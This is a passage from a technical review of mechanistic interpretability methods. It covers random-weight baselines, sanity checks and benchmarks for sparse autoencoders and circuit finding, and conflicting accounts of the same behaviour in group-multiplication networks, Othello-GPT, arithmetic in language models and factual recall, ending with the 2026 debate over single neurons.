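*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Thomas Heap and three colleagues at the University of Bristol, ran this test on sparse autoencoders. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The researchers used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made random versions by replacing the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. In some versions they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words when they enter the model. As a control with no consistent structure, they ran the trained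 model but gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

They then trained autoencoders on all these versions and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1, described each feature using passages that activated it. Llama then used the description to predict whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. A feature gets a high interpretability score if these predictions are accurate.

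For the largest Pythia model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores, while the control scored only slightly above chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

The features help to explain this result. One feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in the names of a place (Starkville), a superhero (Tony Stark) and a company (Stark Raving Solutions). Llama described it as nouns for people or bodies with authority over something, but it was just a feature for the text "Stark". Random networks can have such features because a word enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers scramble that list in much the same way.

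If we ignore the non-linear steps between layers, inputs that are sparse sums of directions produce activations that are also sparse sums of directions, whatever the weights are. For example, suppose an input is 2d₁ + 3d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are two directions from a long list. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights, W, gives 2Wd₁ + 3Wd₂, which is again a sum of two directions with the same strengths as before. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with non-linear steps also preserve this structure, and may even make it sparser, but they did not settle which effect matters more in language models.

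The random network therefore differs from the salmon, whose active voxels were noise, because it really does have a direction for "Stark", and the autoencoder may be describing it correctly. The experiment shows that a high score does not establish that the network learned what the autoencoder found. The features of a trained network may still be learned, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown otherwise.

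They also found a measure that does separate the two kinds of network. For each feature, they worked out how its activation was spread over different words, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word i. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low. High entropy is not enough by itself, because the control's meaningless features had it too. But only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions, a difference hidden by averaging the interpretability scores.

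Other studies have found clearer gaps between trained and random networks. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, the trained version got much better interpretability scores than a random one. A 2024 study found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small groups of a model's individual dimensions instead of training an autoencoder. Its average detection scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random versions of them, where guessing would score 0.5. In two of the random models, none of the 175 features tested reached the threshold of 0.75, and in the third only 11 did. The result of a random-weight test therefore depends a good deal on the tool and the score used.

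Causal methods can also fail such tests. Sutter and colleagues found nearly perfect matches between algorithms and networks with random weights when they allowed sufficiently flexible alignment maps.

### Random networks as a yardstick

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects results like these for probes, autoencoders, circuits and maps of which parts of an input mattered most. It adds an example that closely follows the original salmon study. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a random version of BERT, an early Google language model, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several were statistically significant. This is the easy case, because the researchers deliberately tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, and that correction should remove the false positives.

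A harder case is a probe that does much better than guessing on a trained network but would do equally well on a random one. To detect this, the paper proposes running the same method on a number of random networks, B, and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 of them do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the trained network's score is not unusual. With only 20 random networks, p can still fall just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, if none of them scores as high as the trained one.

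Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but in no layer did they do significantly better than in 100 random versions of the network. Words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful" reveal a lot about a review, and a random network preserves some information about which words it received, so probes can detect sentiment there too. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did significantly better than in the random versions only in the middle layers. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add.

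The choice of random network affects what the test can show. In another experiment, the researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations on their names. For the random network, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than those on the random layers. Much of the model's "map of the world" was therefore in its embeddings. Training had produced the embeddings too, so the result helps to locate the map but does not show that the map is an illusion. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested whether the model had learned any map.

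The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability study can go wrong:

- The result may change with the sample or the random seed, or may come from too many uncorrected tests.
- No explanation of the permitted kind may fit the network well.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The researcher may measure one thing and claim another, for instance by showing that a probe can read a concept and concluding that the network computes it.

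Ordinary statistics can deal with the first problem, and random networks expose much of the last. Random networks help little when several explanations fit, which the paper treats as the most serious problem. The competing circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted would all still fit even if every random network scored zero. The paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit and trying to shrink it. Shrinking it mostly means restricting the kinds of explanation allowed for probes and autoencoders, and trying more varied interventions for circuits.

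One objection is that an explanation doesn't need such a test if it is useful, for example for controlling the model. But according to the paper, usefulness scores need a comparison too, since a random explanation might be just as useful.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They left the language model, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B, unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In some tests they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in others they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so that chance largely determined which passages activated each feature. In a milder version, the directions started at random values and training could move them only part of the way to where they would otherwise have ended up.

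The reported scores for these baselines nearly matched those of fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a single feature that predicts a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. In the editing test, some features of a sentence about Paris were given the values they would have for Tokyo. The test checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still predicted that its people speak French.

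The results look different when we separate the baselines.

| Autoencoder | Share of variation explained | Editing score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions limited to the area around a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different autoencoder designs but show the same pattern. Only the mildest baseline, "Soft-Frozen", comes close to full training, and it is much less random than its name suggests. Its directions had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, but this still left them plenty of room to learn. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in such a large space a random starting point is almost at right angles to any particular target, with a typical overlap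 of only about 0.02. A direction can therefore keep an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with the target, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

The strongest evidence against the usual scores comes from predicting concepts with a single feature. In one comparison, autoencoders with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues think that some of the tens of thousands of features in these autoencoders will match a concept by chance. Although the directions are random, the encoder still learns from the activations of a trained language model, so some of the features it finds may be real. Korznikov and colleagues therefore present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

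In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the reliability of six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. For one of these scores, researchers train a probe on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are male. They then switch off the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. At some settings, this score fell as the autoencoder was trained further, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Another score had the same fault.

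Chanin also trained four similar versions of an autoencoder three times each. Only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the versions, and 4 of those 7 measured only how well the autoencoder rebuilt activations. Researchers use such comparisons to decide which designs to develop further, so chance may have influenced which tools the field now uses. The most reliable score was a form of concept prediction that used 113 datasets. Korznikov and colleagues had used only five, so their result for random directions may not hold with all 113.

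### Planted features

Researchers can avoid these indirect scores by making artificial activations from features they chose. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They also set the autoencoders to the correct total number of features and the correct number to use at a time.

When all the features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK autoencoders, which apply the limit across a batch of activations rather than to each one, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67 per cent of the variation. The researchers then made some features far more common than others, as in real text. All four designs now explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three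 recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well even when most of the directions it has learned are wrong.

Autoencoders' ability to recover planted features depends heavily on how many features there are per dimension. Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, or 2 per dimension, and their autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was right. Korznikov and colleagues' test had 32 per dimension. Nobody knows how many features per dimension a language model has.

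To make the artificial data more realistic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, made some tend to occur together, and arranged many in hierarchies, so that a feature such as "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" was. None of the five designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. The design that recovered them best was poor at rebuilding the activations. Another design got better at rebuilding by using accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features.

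Researchers had already seen the same pattern in real language models, where the design that did best on SAEBench was also poor at rebuilding activations, and this is a reason to take the artificial data seriously. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built every activation as a sum of directions, so their benchmark assumes the linear representation hypothesis. They describe the benchmark as a minimum standard, because a design that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. A perfect score would show that an autoencoder can find linear features where they exist, but not that language models have them.

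### Planted circuits

Circuit-finding methods need a different test, on networks where researchers know which parts carry out the computation. A program called Tracr can turn a short algorithm directly into a transformer, but most of the transformer's weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used such networks as templates to train more realistic ones.

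Researchers trained a new network to carry out a known algorithm, with each step assigned to a part of the network. During training, they repeatedly swapped in values from another input, both at a step of the algorithm and at the matching part of the network, and penalised the network if its output differed from the algorithm's. They also swapped values in parts with no assigned step and penalised any change in the output, to stop the network from computing part of the answer there. Without this second penalty, those parts still affected the output.

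The collection contains 86 small networks. One does the task from the sentence about Juana, Kristi and the mango, using a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in the language model GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the others, scoring each method on how well it separated connections inside the planted circuit from those outside it.

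ACDC, which uses patching to test individual connections, did clearly better than subnetwork probing on the planted circuits. The two methods had seemed about equally good in earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand. A faster method that estimates the effect of patching from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, did badly on the planted circuits, but a refined version of it did about as well as ACDC.

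Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these simple networks will not give faithful results on large language models, but their explanation for the gradient method's poor results casts doubt on this. The networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because the researchers trained them until they passed every swapping test perfectly. If so, the method may have failed because of this training and could do better on ordinary networks. The planted circuits may not be entirely accurate either. When the researchers set the values of parts to zero instead of swapping them, some parts outside the circuits affected the output, though many people consider that kind of test unreliable.

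Each network also does only one task, and the researchers gave it a compact circuit on purpose. The benchmark can therefore show which method is best at finding compact circuits, but not whether a language model that does thousands of tasks has any. For ordinary models, researchers have to test each proposed circuit separately. Software is making these tests easier to run. *CircuitKIT* (2026), for example, combines thirteen circuit-finding methods with six diagnostic tests and matched baselines in one library.

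## One behaviour studied with different tools

Ordinary networks have no planted circuits, so researchers have no known correct answer to check their findings against. They can still compare the results of using different tools to study the same behaviour. Two accounts may disagree because one is based on misleading results, because the networks work differently, or because the accounts describe the same computation at different levels of detail.

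### Combining two shuffles

Rearranging five cards in one fixed way and then in another has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The 120 possible rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group, and researchers have trained small networks to take any two of them and output the single equivalent. The main networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and there are only 14,400 possible inputs, so this should be an easy case.

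Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, provides ways of replacing each rearrangement with a matrix (a table of numbers), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two rearrangements. Each way of doing this is called a representation, written ρ. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and gives each candidate answer c a score:

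score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and tr (the trace) is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c⁻¹ undoes the other two rearrangements, which happens when c is the right answer.

This approach grew out of earlier work on networks that add numbers on a clock face. That work used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. The transform also has a version for rearrangements. Chughtai and colleagues found that just two representations accounted for nearly all the weights that read the inputs. The predicted scores explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores. When they removed the part of the hidden activations that matched the product matrix for the more important representation, the network did worse than guessing.

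Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They too noticed early on that the activations were concentrated on a few representations. But they then plotted the values each neuron receives before the ReLU step, which sets negative values to zero, and found that most neurons received only a handful of distinct values.

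Suppose such a neuron tests whether card 1 ends up in place 5. The first rearrangement moves card 1 to one of five places, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on which. The second rearrangement moves a card to place 5, and the neuron also receives the number for the place that card came from, with its sign reversed. If card 1 goes to place 2, and the second rearrangement moves the card in place 2 to place 5, the neuron receives −2 + 2 = 0. If the second rearrangement instead takes the card from place 4, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4. The ReLU would turn this into zero as well, but a partner neuron with all the signs reversed outputs 4. Both neurons therefore output zero only when card 1 ends up in place 5.

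The rearrangements that put card 1 in place 5 form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks that a group can be divided into. With five cards and five places there are 25 such cosets, and knowing which of them contain a rearrangement is enough to identify it. In the 228 networks that Stander and colleagues trained, some of them on six cards, the great majority of neurons received almost exactly the same value from every rearrangement in a coset.

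We cannot tell from the networks' scores which account is right. For the most important representation, the trace equals the number of cards that c and the right answer put in the same place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. A network that counted shared cosets would rank the candidates in the same order. Chughtai's team also recovered the product matrix from the hidden layer but, as with any probe, this does not show that the layer computed it by multiplying matrices.

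Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in one trivial case, where the matrices are single numbers. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which ignores minus signs. The coset account, unlike the matrix account, predicts that this should help, because one neuron can then do what otherwise takes two. The networks' average loss (a measure of error) fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion.

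In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real features of the same structure. In the most important representation, the matrices act on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced points, and every matrix moves these points into one another's places. (With four cards, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.) A neuron's input measures how far one of these points lies along a fixed direction after the matrix has moved it. The point can land in only five places, which explains why the input takes so few values. Because the matrix that moves the point comes from a single representation, the neuron's weights also belong to that one representation.

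This structure explained why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the common one needs a set of only 5 points, and so at least 25 neurons, whereas the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

They also devised a stricter test of the competing accounts. A program should be able to use a good account to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. The program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly and calculates how far the right answer leads the others. It then checks whether the real network differs too little from the ideal one to overturn that lead. The program must assume the worst case for anything the account leaves unexplained.

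On 100 networks, trying every input took 2.2 seconds per network and confirmed almost perfect accuracy. A check based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed accuracy of 50.4 per cent on average, with nearly 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 per cent for the rest. A check based on the coset account guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. This is only weak evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices that may be too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. The interventions were therefore weaker evidence for the account than they had seemed.

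The networks here were of the same kind, and the difference in tools explains much of the disagreement. A Fourier transform can identify a neuron's representation but does not show how the neuron uses it. Chughtai's team filled that gap with matrix multiplication, the operation that the mathematics of their tool suggests. Plots of raw values revealed the cosets but did not show how the neurons worked together. The two teams disagreed about the algorithm even though their descriptions of individual neurons were compatible, and neither had the full algorithm. Even Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

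### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board, and a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so a square can change colour many times during a game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network of 25 million parameters on 20 million random games. It saw only lists of moves, never a board, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Another copy, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, still made almost no errors, so the network had not just memorised games.

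The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Small neural networks used as probes reached an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

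Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. As the opening section described, linear probes became 99 per cent accurate when they had to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic. Let "black" and "mine" be +1, and "white" and "yours" be −1, and let the turn be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

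colour = owner × turn

If the network has a direction for "mine", a high score along it means "black" on one move and "white" on the next. A linear probe for colour has fixed weights, so it cannot reverse the score's meaning every other move, but a non-linear probe can learn to multiply the score by a sign that depends on whose turn it is.

This also suggests why the original linear probes did as well as they did. On average, about 53 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to the 75 per cent that Nanda and colleagues obtained with the old labels.

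Nanda and colleagues then tested the new coding by changing the network's activations. To change how the network represented a disc, Li and colleagues had adjusted its activations repeatedly until the non-linear probe decoded a different board. Nanda and colleagues instead added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction. They then counted the errors in the network's predicted moves, judged against the legal moves on the altered board. The average was 2.72 errors without intervention, 0.12 with the old method and 0.10 with the new one. The team also found parts of the network that drew information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that drew only from the opponent's. That finding did not depend on the probes, so it is independent support for the new coding.

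Othello-GPT is therefore evidence against the simple view that tools trap researchers in a theory. The original result went against the linear hypothesis, and a new choice of labels then revealed a simpler structure that led to testable predictions. But the right labels could not come from the tool, and Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also show that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on how the feature is named. A neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly. Anyone free to rename features can therefore defend the linear hypothesis against almost any counterexample. The relabelling is credible in this case because evidence from outside the probes supports it.

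In 2024, Huben and colleagues reported that their sparse autoencoder, a tool that needs no labels, found only 9 of 180 features of the board. If researchers had started with that tool, they could easily have concluded that the network did not represent the board.

Later work has mostly supported the existence of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a different method on seven kinds of language model and again found evidence of its layout. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, examined whether simpler information could explain the probes' success. Garg measures a probe's score on a scale between a floor, which is what simple facts about the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the whole input:

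share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that scores 0.6 has achieved half the possible gain over the floor if the floor is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.8, but no gain if the floor is also 0.6. Probes for Othello-GPT's board state do score above the floor, most clearly when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

The network also seems to store only one linear copy of it. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the directions that their probes used and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 per cent to 33 per cent, which is chance level for three options. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe a version of this test that repeats the removal several times, because a network may store the same information along more than one direction.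 Here one round was enough to reduce accuracy to chance, although the test could have missed a non-linear copy.

### A board or a bag of rules?

The probes revealed a representation of the board but did not explain how the network computes it. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked at individual neurons and found many local rules. One early neuron follows roughly this rule: if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors.

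Other neurons recognise the lines of discs that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the eight layers matched about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a collection of such rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a more compact algorithm.

This account is compatible with the board, since the network may use the rules to calculate it. It is harder to say whether there is also "an algorithm". Readers of the post pointed out that tracking a game move by move can take up to 60 steps in sequence, while the network has only eight layers. It also cannot reuse the finished board from the previous move, because that board becomes available only in a late layer, where the early layers working on the next move cannot use it. The network therefore has to do many checks at once.

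One commenter compared this to a program that checks legal moves with a few loops. A processor runs those loops as a long series of small checks. If the checks all ran in parallel, an observer might not see a program. On this view, the useful test is whether a short description generates all the rules, for example by repeating the same rule for every square. If it does, "algorithm" and "bag of heuristics" could both describe the network. If each square has its own unrelated shortcuts, with different errors in rare positions, "bag of heuristics" is the better description.

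Singh and colleagues used decision trees to automate the search for rules. A decision tree predicts a neuron's output by asking a few yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A decision tree can describe a neuron only as a set of rules, so the successes naturally look like rules. The failures are informative, though, because more than half of the neurons in that layer did not pass the 70 per cent mark.

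The researchers then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, recognised a particular pattern. The probability of a legal move fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 5.8 per cent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 1.5 per cent where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do some of what the trees describe, but the network must have other ways to find the move. Singh and colleagues say that their method assumes neurons are the natural units, and they cite Maar's (2025) work on circuits for turning discs over that do not follow such rules.

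Nanda and colleagues had already found hints that the network used more than one method. From about the middle of a game, it sometimes identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the whole board. Even late in the game, changing the represented board still changed the network's moves, so it seems to use both the board and some shortcut.

In some disagreements about Othello-GPT, the two sides are describing different networks. Li's team also trained a version on championship games, which predicted an illegal move about 5 per cent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts Vafa and colleagues' finding that this version could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. The claim that "Othello-GPT has a world model"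 may therefore be true of one version and misleading about the other.

Cao and colleagues studied the game's rules in the random-game version. They found that an illegal move tends to change the size of the step from one activation to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, a detector based on this change picked out the illegal one 68 per cent of the time. The best of eight autoencoder designs raised the rate to about 75 per cent, but only some of the designs helped. The result is a correlation, and they leave open whether the network uses this signal.

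### Three accounts of addition

Addition on a clock face is also a group operation. On a clock with 113 hours, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. The networks that researchers studied first represent each number as a set of angles and add numbers by adding their angles. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is their matrix method in the special case where the matrices are rotations.

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design could lead it to a different method, and named the two methods "Clock" and "Pizza". The difference seemed to come from the networks rather than the tools. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such methods differ only in the details. The researchers had expected to find the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a few remainders can identify a number. For instance, 11 is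 the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. The networks did not fit the theorem exactly, so the researchers proposed an approximate version, in which the network sorts numbers into rough cosets in several ways and combines the results. The same idea links clock arithmetic to the card-shuffling networks. The networks' weights still differ, and predicting the effect of changing one weight requires the more detailed account.

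In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied how language models do the ordinary addition they learn from text. They used activation patching to find the parts that mattered, then recorded which pairs of numbers activated each important neuron. They found neurons that responded to simple conditions, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain last digit, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". About 1.5 per cent of the neurons in a layer were enough to account for most of the models' performance.

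Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a shape in the activations instead. They found that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a helix, a curve that goes round several circles while moving steadily forward. One of the circles repeats every 10 numbers, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. In their account, the model combines the helices of two numbers to produce the helix of their sum. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia, so a difference between networks cannot explain why one team found rules and the other found trigonometry.

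Anthropic's researchers used a third method in 2025. They replaced parts of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoders, which describe a layer's work in terms of sparse features, and drew an attribution graph of how the features influence one another. For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and together they gave 95.

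These accounts can fit together. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. A neuron that is active only near 180 degrees would appear in Nikankin's list as a rule for answers ending in 5, and a feature in the same place would appear in Anthropic's graph as a last-digit feature. The forward movement of the helix could supply the size estimate. If that estimate places the answer between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

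The remaining disagreement is about how general the method is. If the model adds angles, moving one input a single step round the circles and along the helix should raise every answer by one. If it relies on separate rules, the same change might work for some sums but not others. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with points on the fitted helix, and the model still added well. This shows that the helix contains most of the information about each number that the model needs for addition, but later neurons could still process that information through a list of separate rules.

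Each team described addition in the units of its own tool (neurons, a geometric shape or sparse features), so "heuristics" and "trigonometry" may partly describe the method of study. Anthropic's graph describes a substitute model, which only approximates the original. Its researchers reported that such graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Claude's own explanation of how it added the numbers does conflict with the graph. When asked, Claude described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, but the graph showed no such procedure. Claude had probably learned that explanation from text written by people, separately from learning to add. Asking a model how it works is also a tool, and here it produced the explanation a person would expect.

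### Finding a fact and changing it

Language models can complete a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) asked where in the network this knowledge comes from. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the activations for the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activation at one place at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

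In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise reduced this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last part of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest recovery at layer 15. The team concluded that middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reads its name. They also built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer. It could make a model behave as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, even when the question was reworded, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

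Millière and Buckner share the common expectation that a good explanation of a mechanism should let people edit what the model does. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested one version of this expectation. They measured the tracing effect for many facts at different layers of GPT-J, then tried to edit each fact at those layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

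The correlation between causal tracing effects and editing success was close to zero. Editing worked better in some layers than in others, but knowing the tracing effect as well as the layer explained at most about 3 per cent more of the variation in success than knowing the layer alone. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other versions of the task, including some designed to resemble causal tracing more closely, and still found little connection.

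The two results are compatible as measurements. Tracing shows where restoring information brings back an answer the model has already learned, while editing shows where new weights can produce a different answer. Editing a layer can override a fact even if that layer does not store it, just as an office can change the address on its letters by relabelling the envelopes instead of correcting its records.

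The work of Hase and colleagues did show that ROME's success could no longer count as evidence that facts are stored in the layers it edits, because edits to other layers could succeed too. That left the case for those layers resting on tracing, which has its own weaknesses. Zhang and Nanda reported in 2023 that the peak in the middle layers was much weaker when they replaced the subject with another name instead of adding noise. Noise can produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use, so part of the peak may reflect how the network responds to abnormal activations. Restoring several neighbouring layers together, as Meng's team did in some experiments, also made the peak look sharper than restoring them one at a time.

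Meng and colleagues had studied GPT-J as well as GPT-2 XL, so the choice of network does not explain the mismatch. Much of the confusion came from the word "located", which was used for both where an activation affects the answer and where the weights store the fact. Causal tracing measures only where an activation affects the answer. To show where a fact is stored, researchers would also need to trace how the weights produce it, for example by following recall through individual neurons, as some did in 2026.

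## The dispute over single neurons in 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretability researchers had given up on single neurons because they misread the evidence, some of which he had helped produce. Other teams had already begun to study neurons again with new tools, and more results followed within weeks. Neuroscience moved in the opposite direction, from single cells to populations.

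### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Much of the evidence against neurons came from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories. Its most famous neuron, 4e:55, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their 2020 paper *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described a puzzling circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, and that later neurons could read it back out.

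One explanation was superposition, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this represents no more concepts than giving each neuron its own, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

Concepts stored this way interfere with one another. Suppose "cat" has the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), "chair" has (0.71, 0, 0.71) and "bread" has (0, 0.71, 0.71). A picture of a cat scores 1 for "cat" and 0.5 for each of the other two, so later neurons with a threshold of 0.75 respond only to "cat". A picture of a cat on a chair has the activation (1.41, 0.71, 0.71). It scores 1.5 for "cat", 1.5 for "chair" and 1 for "bread", which is above the threshold although the picture contains no bread. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are present at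 once, and it works best if the network combines concepts that seldom occur together, whether or not they have anything in common.

If a network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways, researchers learn almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a neuron. They would first have to separate the concepts, and sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to do that.

Two studies in 2023 seemed to confirm that researchers could not understand networks by studying single neurons. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, a language model wrote descriptions of another model's neurons, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' outputs. By their most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a small one-layer language model, using a human rater who scored neurons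 and features from a sparse autoencoder on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Anthropic called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" and proposed analysing features instead.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* also describes ordinary networks as tangled, with neurons that mostly "seem to perform many distinct functions". The company tried a different solution, training new networks in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections and hoping they would be easier to follow.

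### Rereading the old examples

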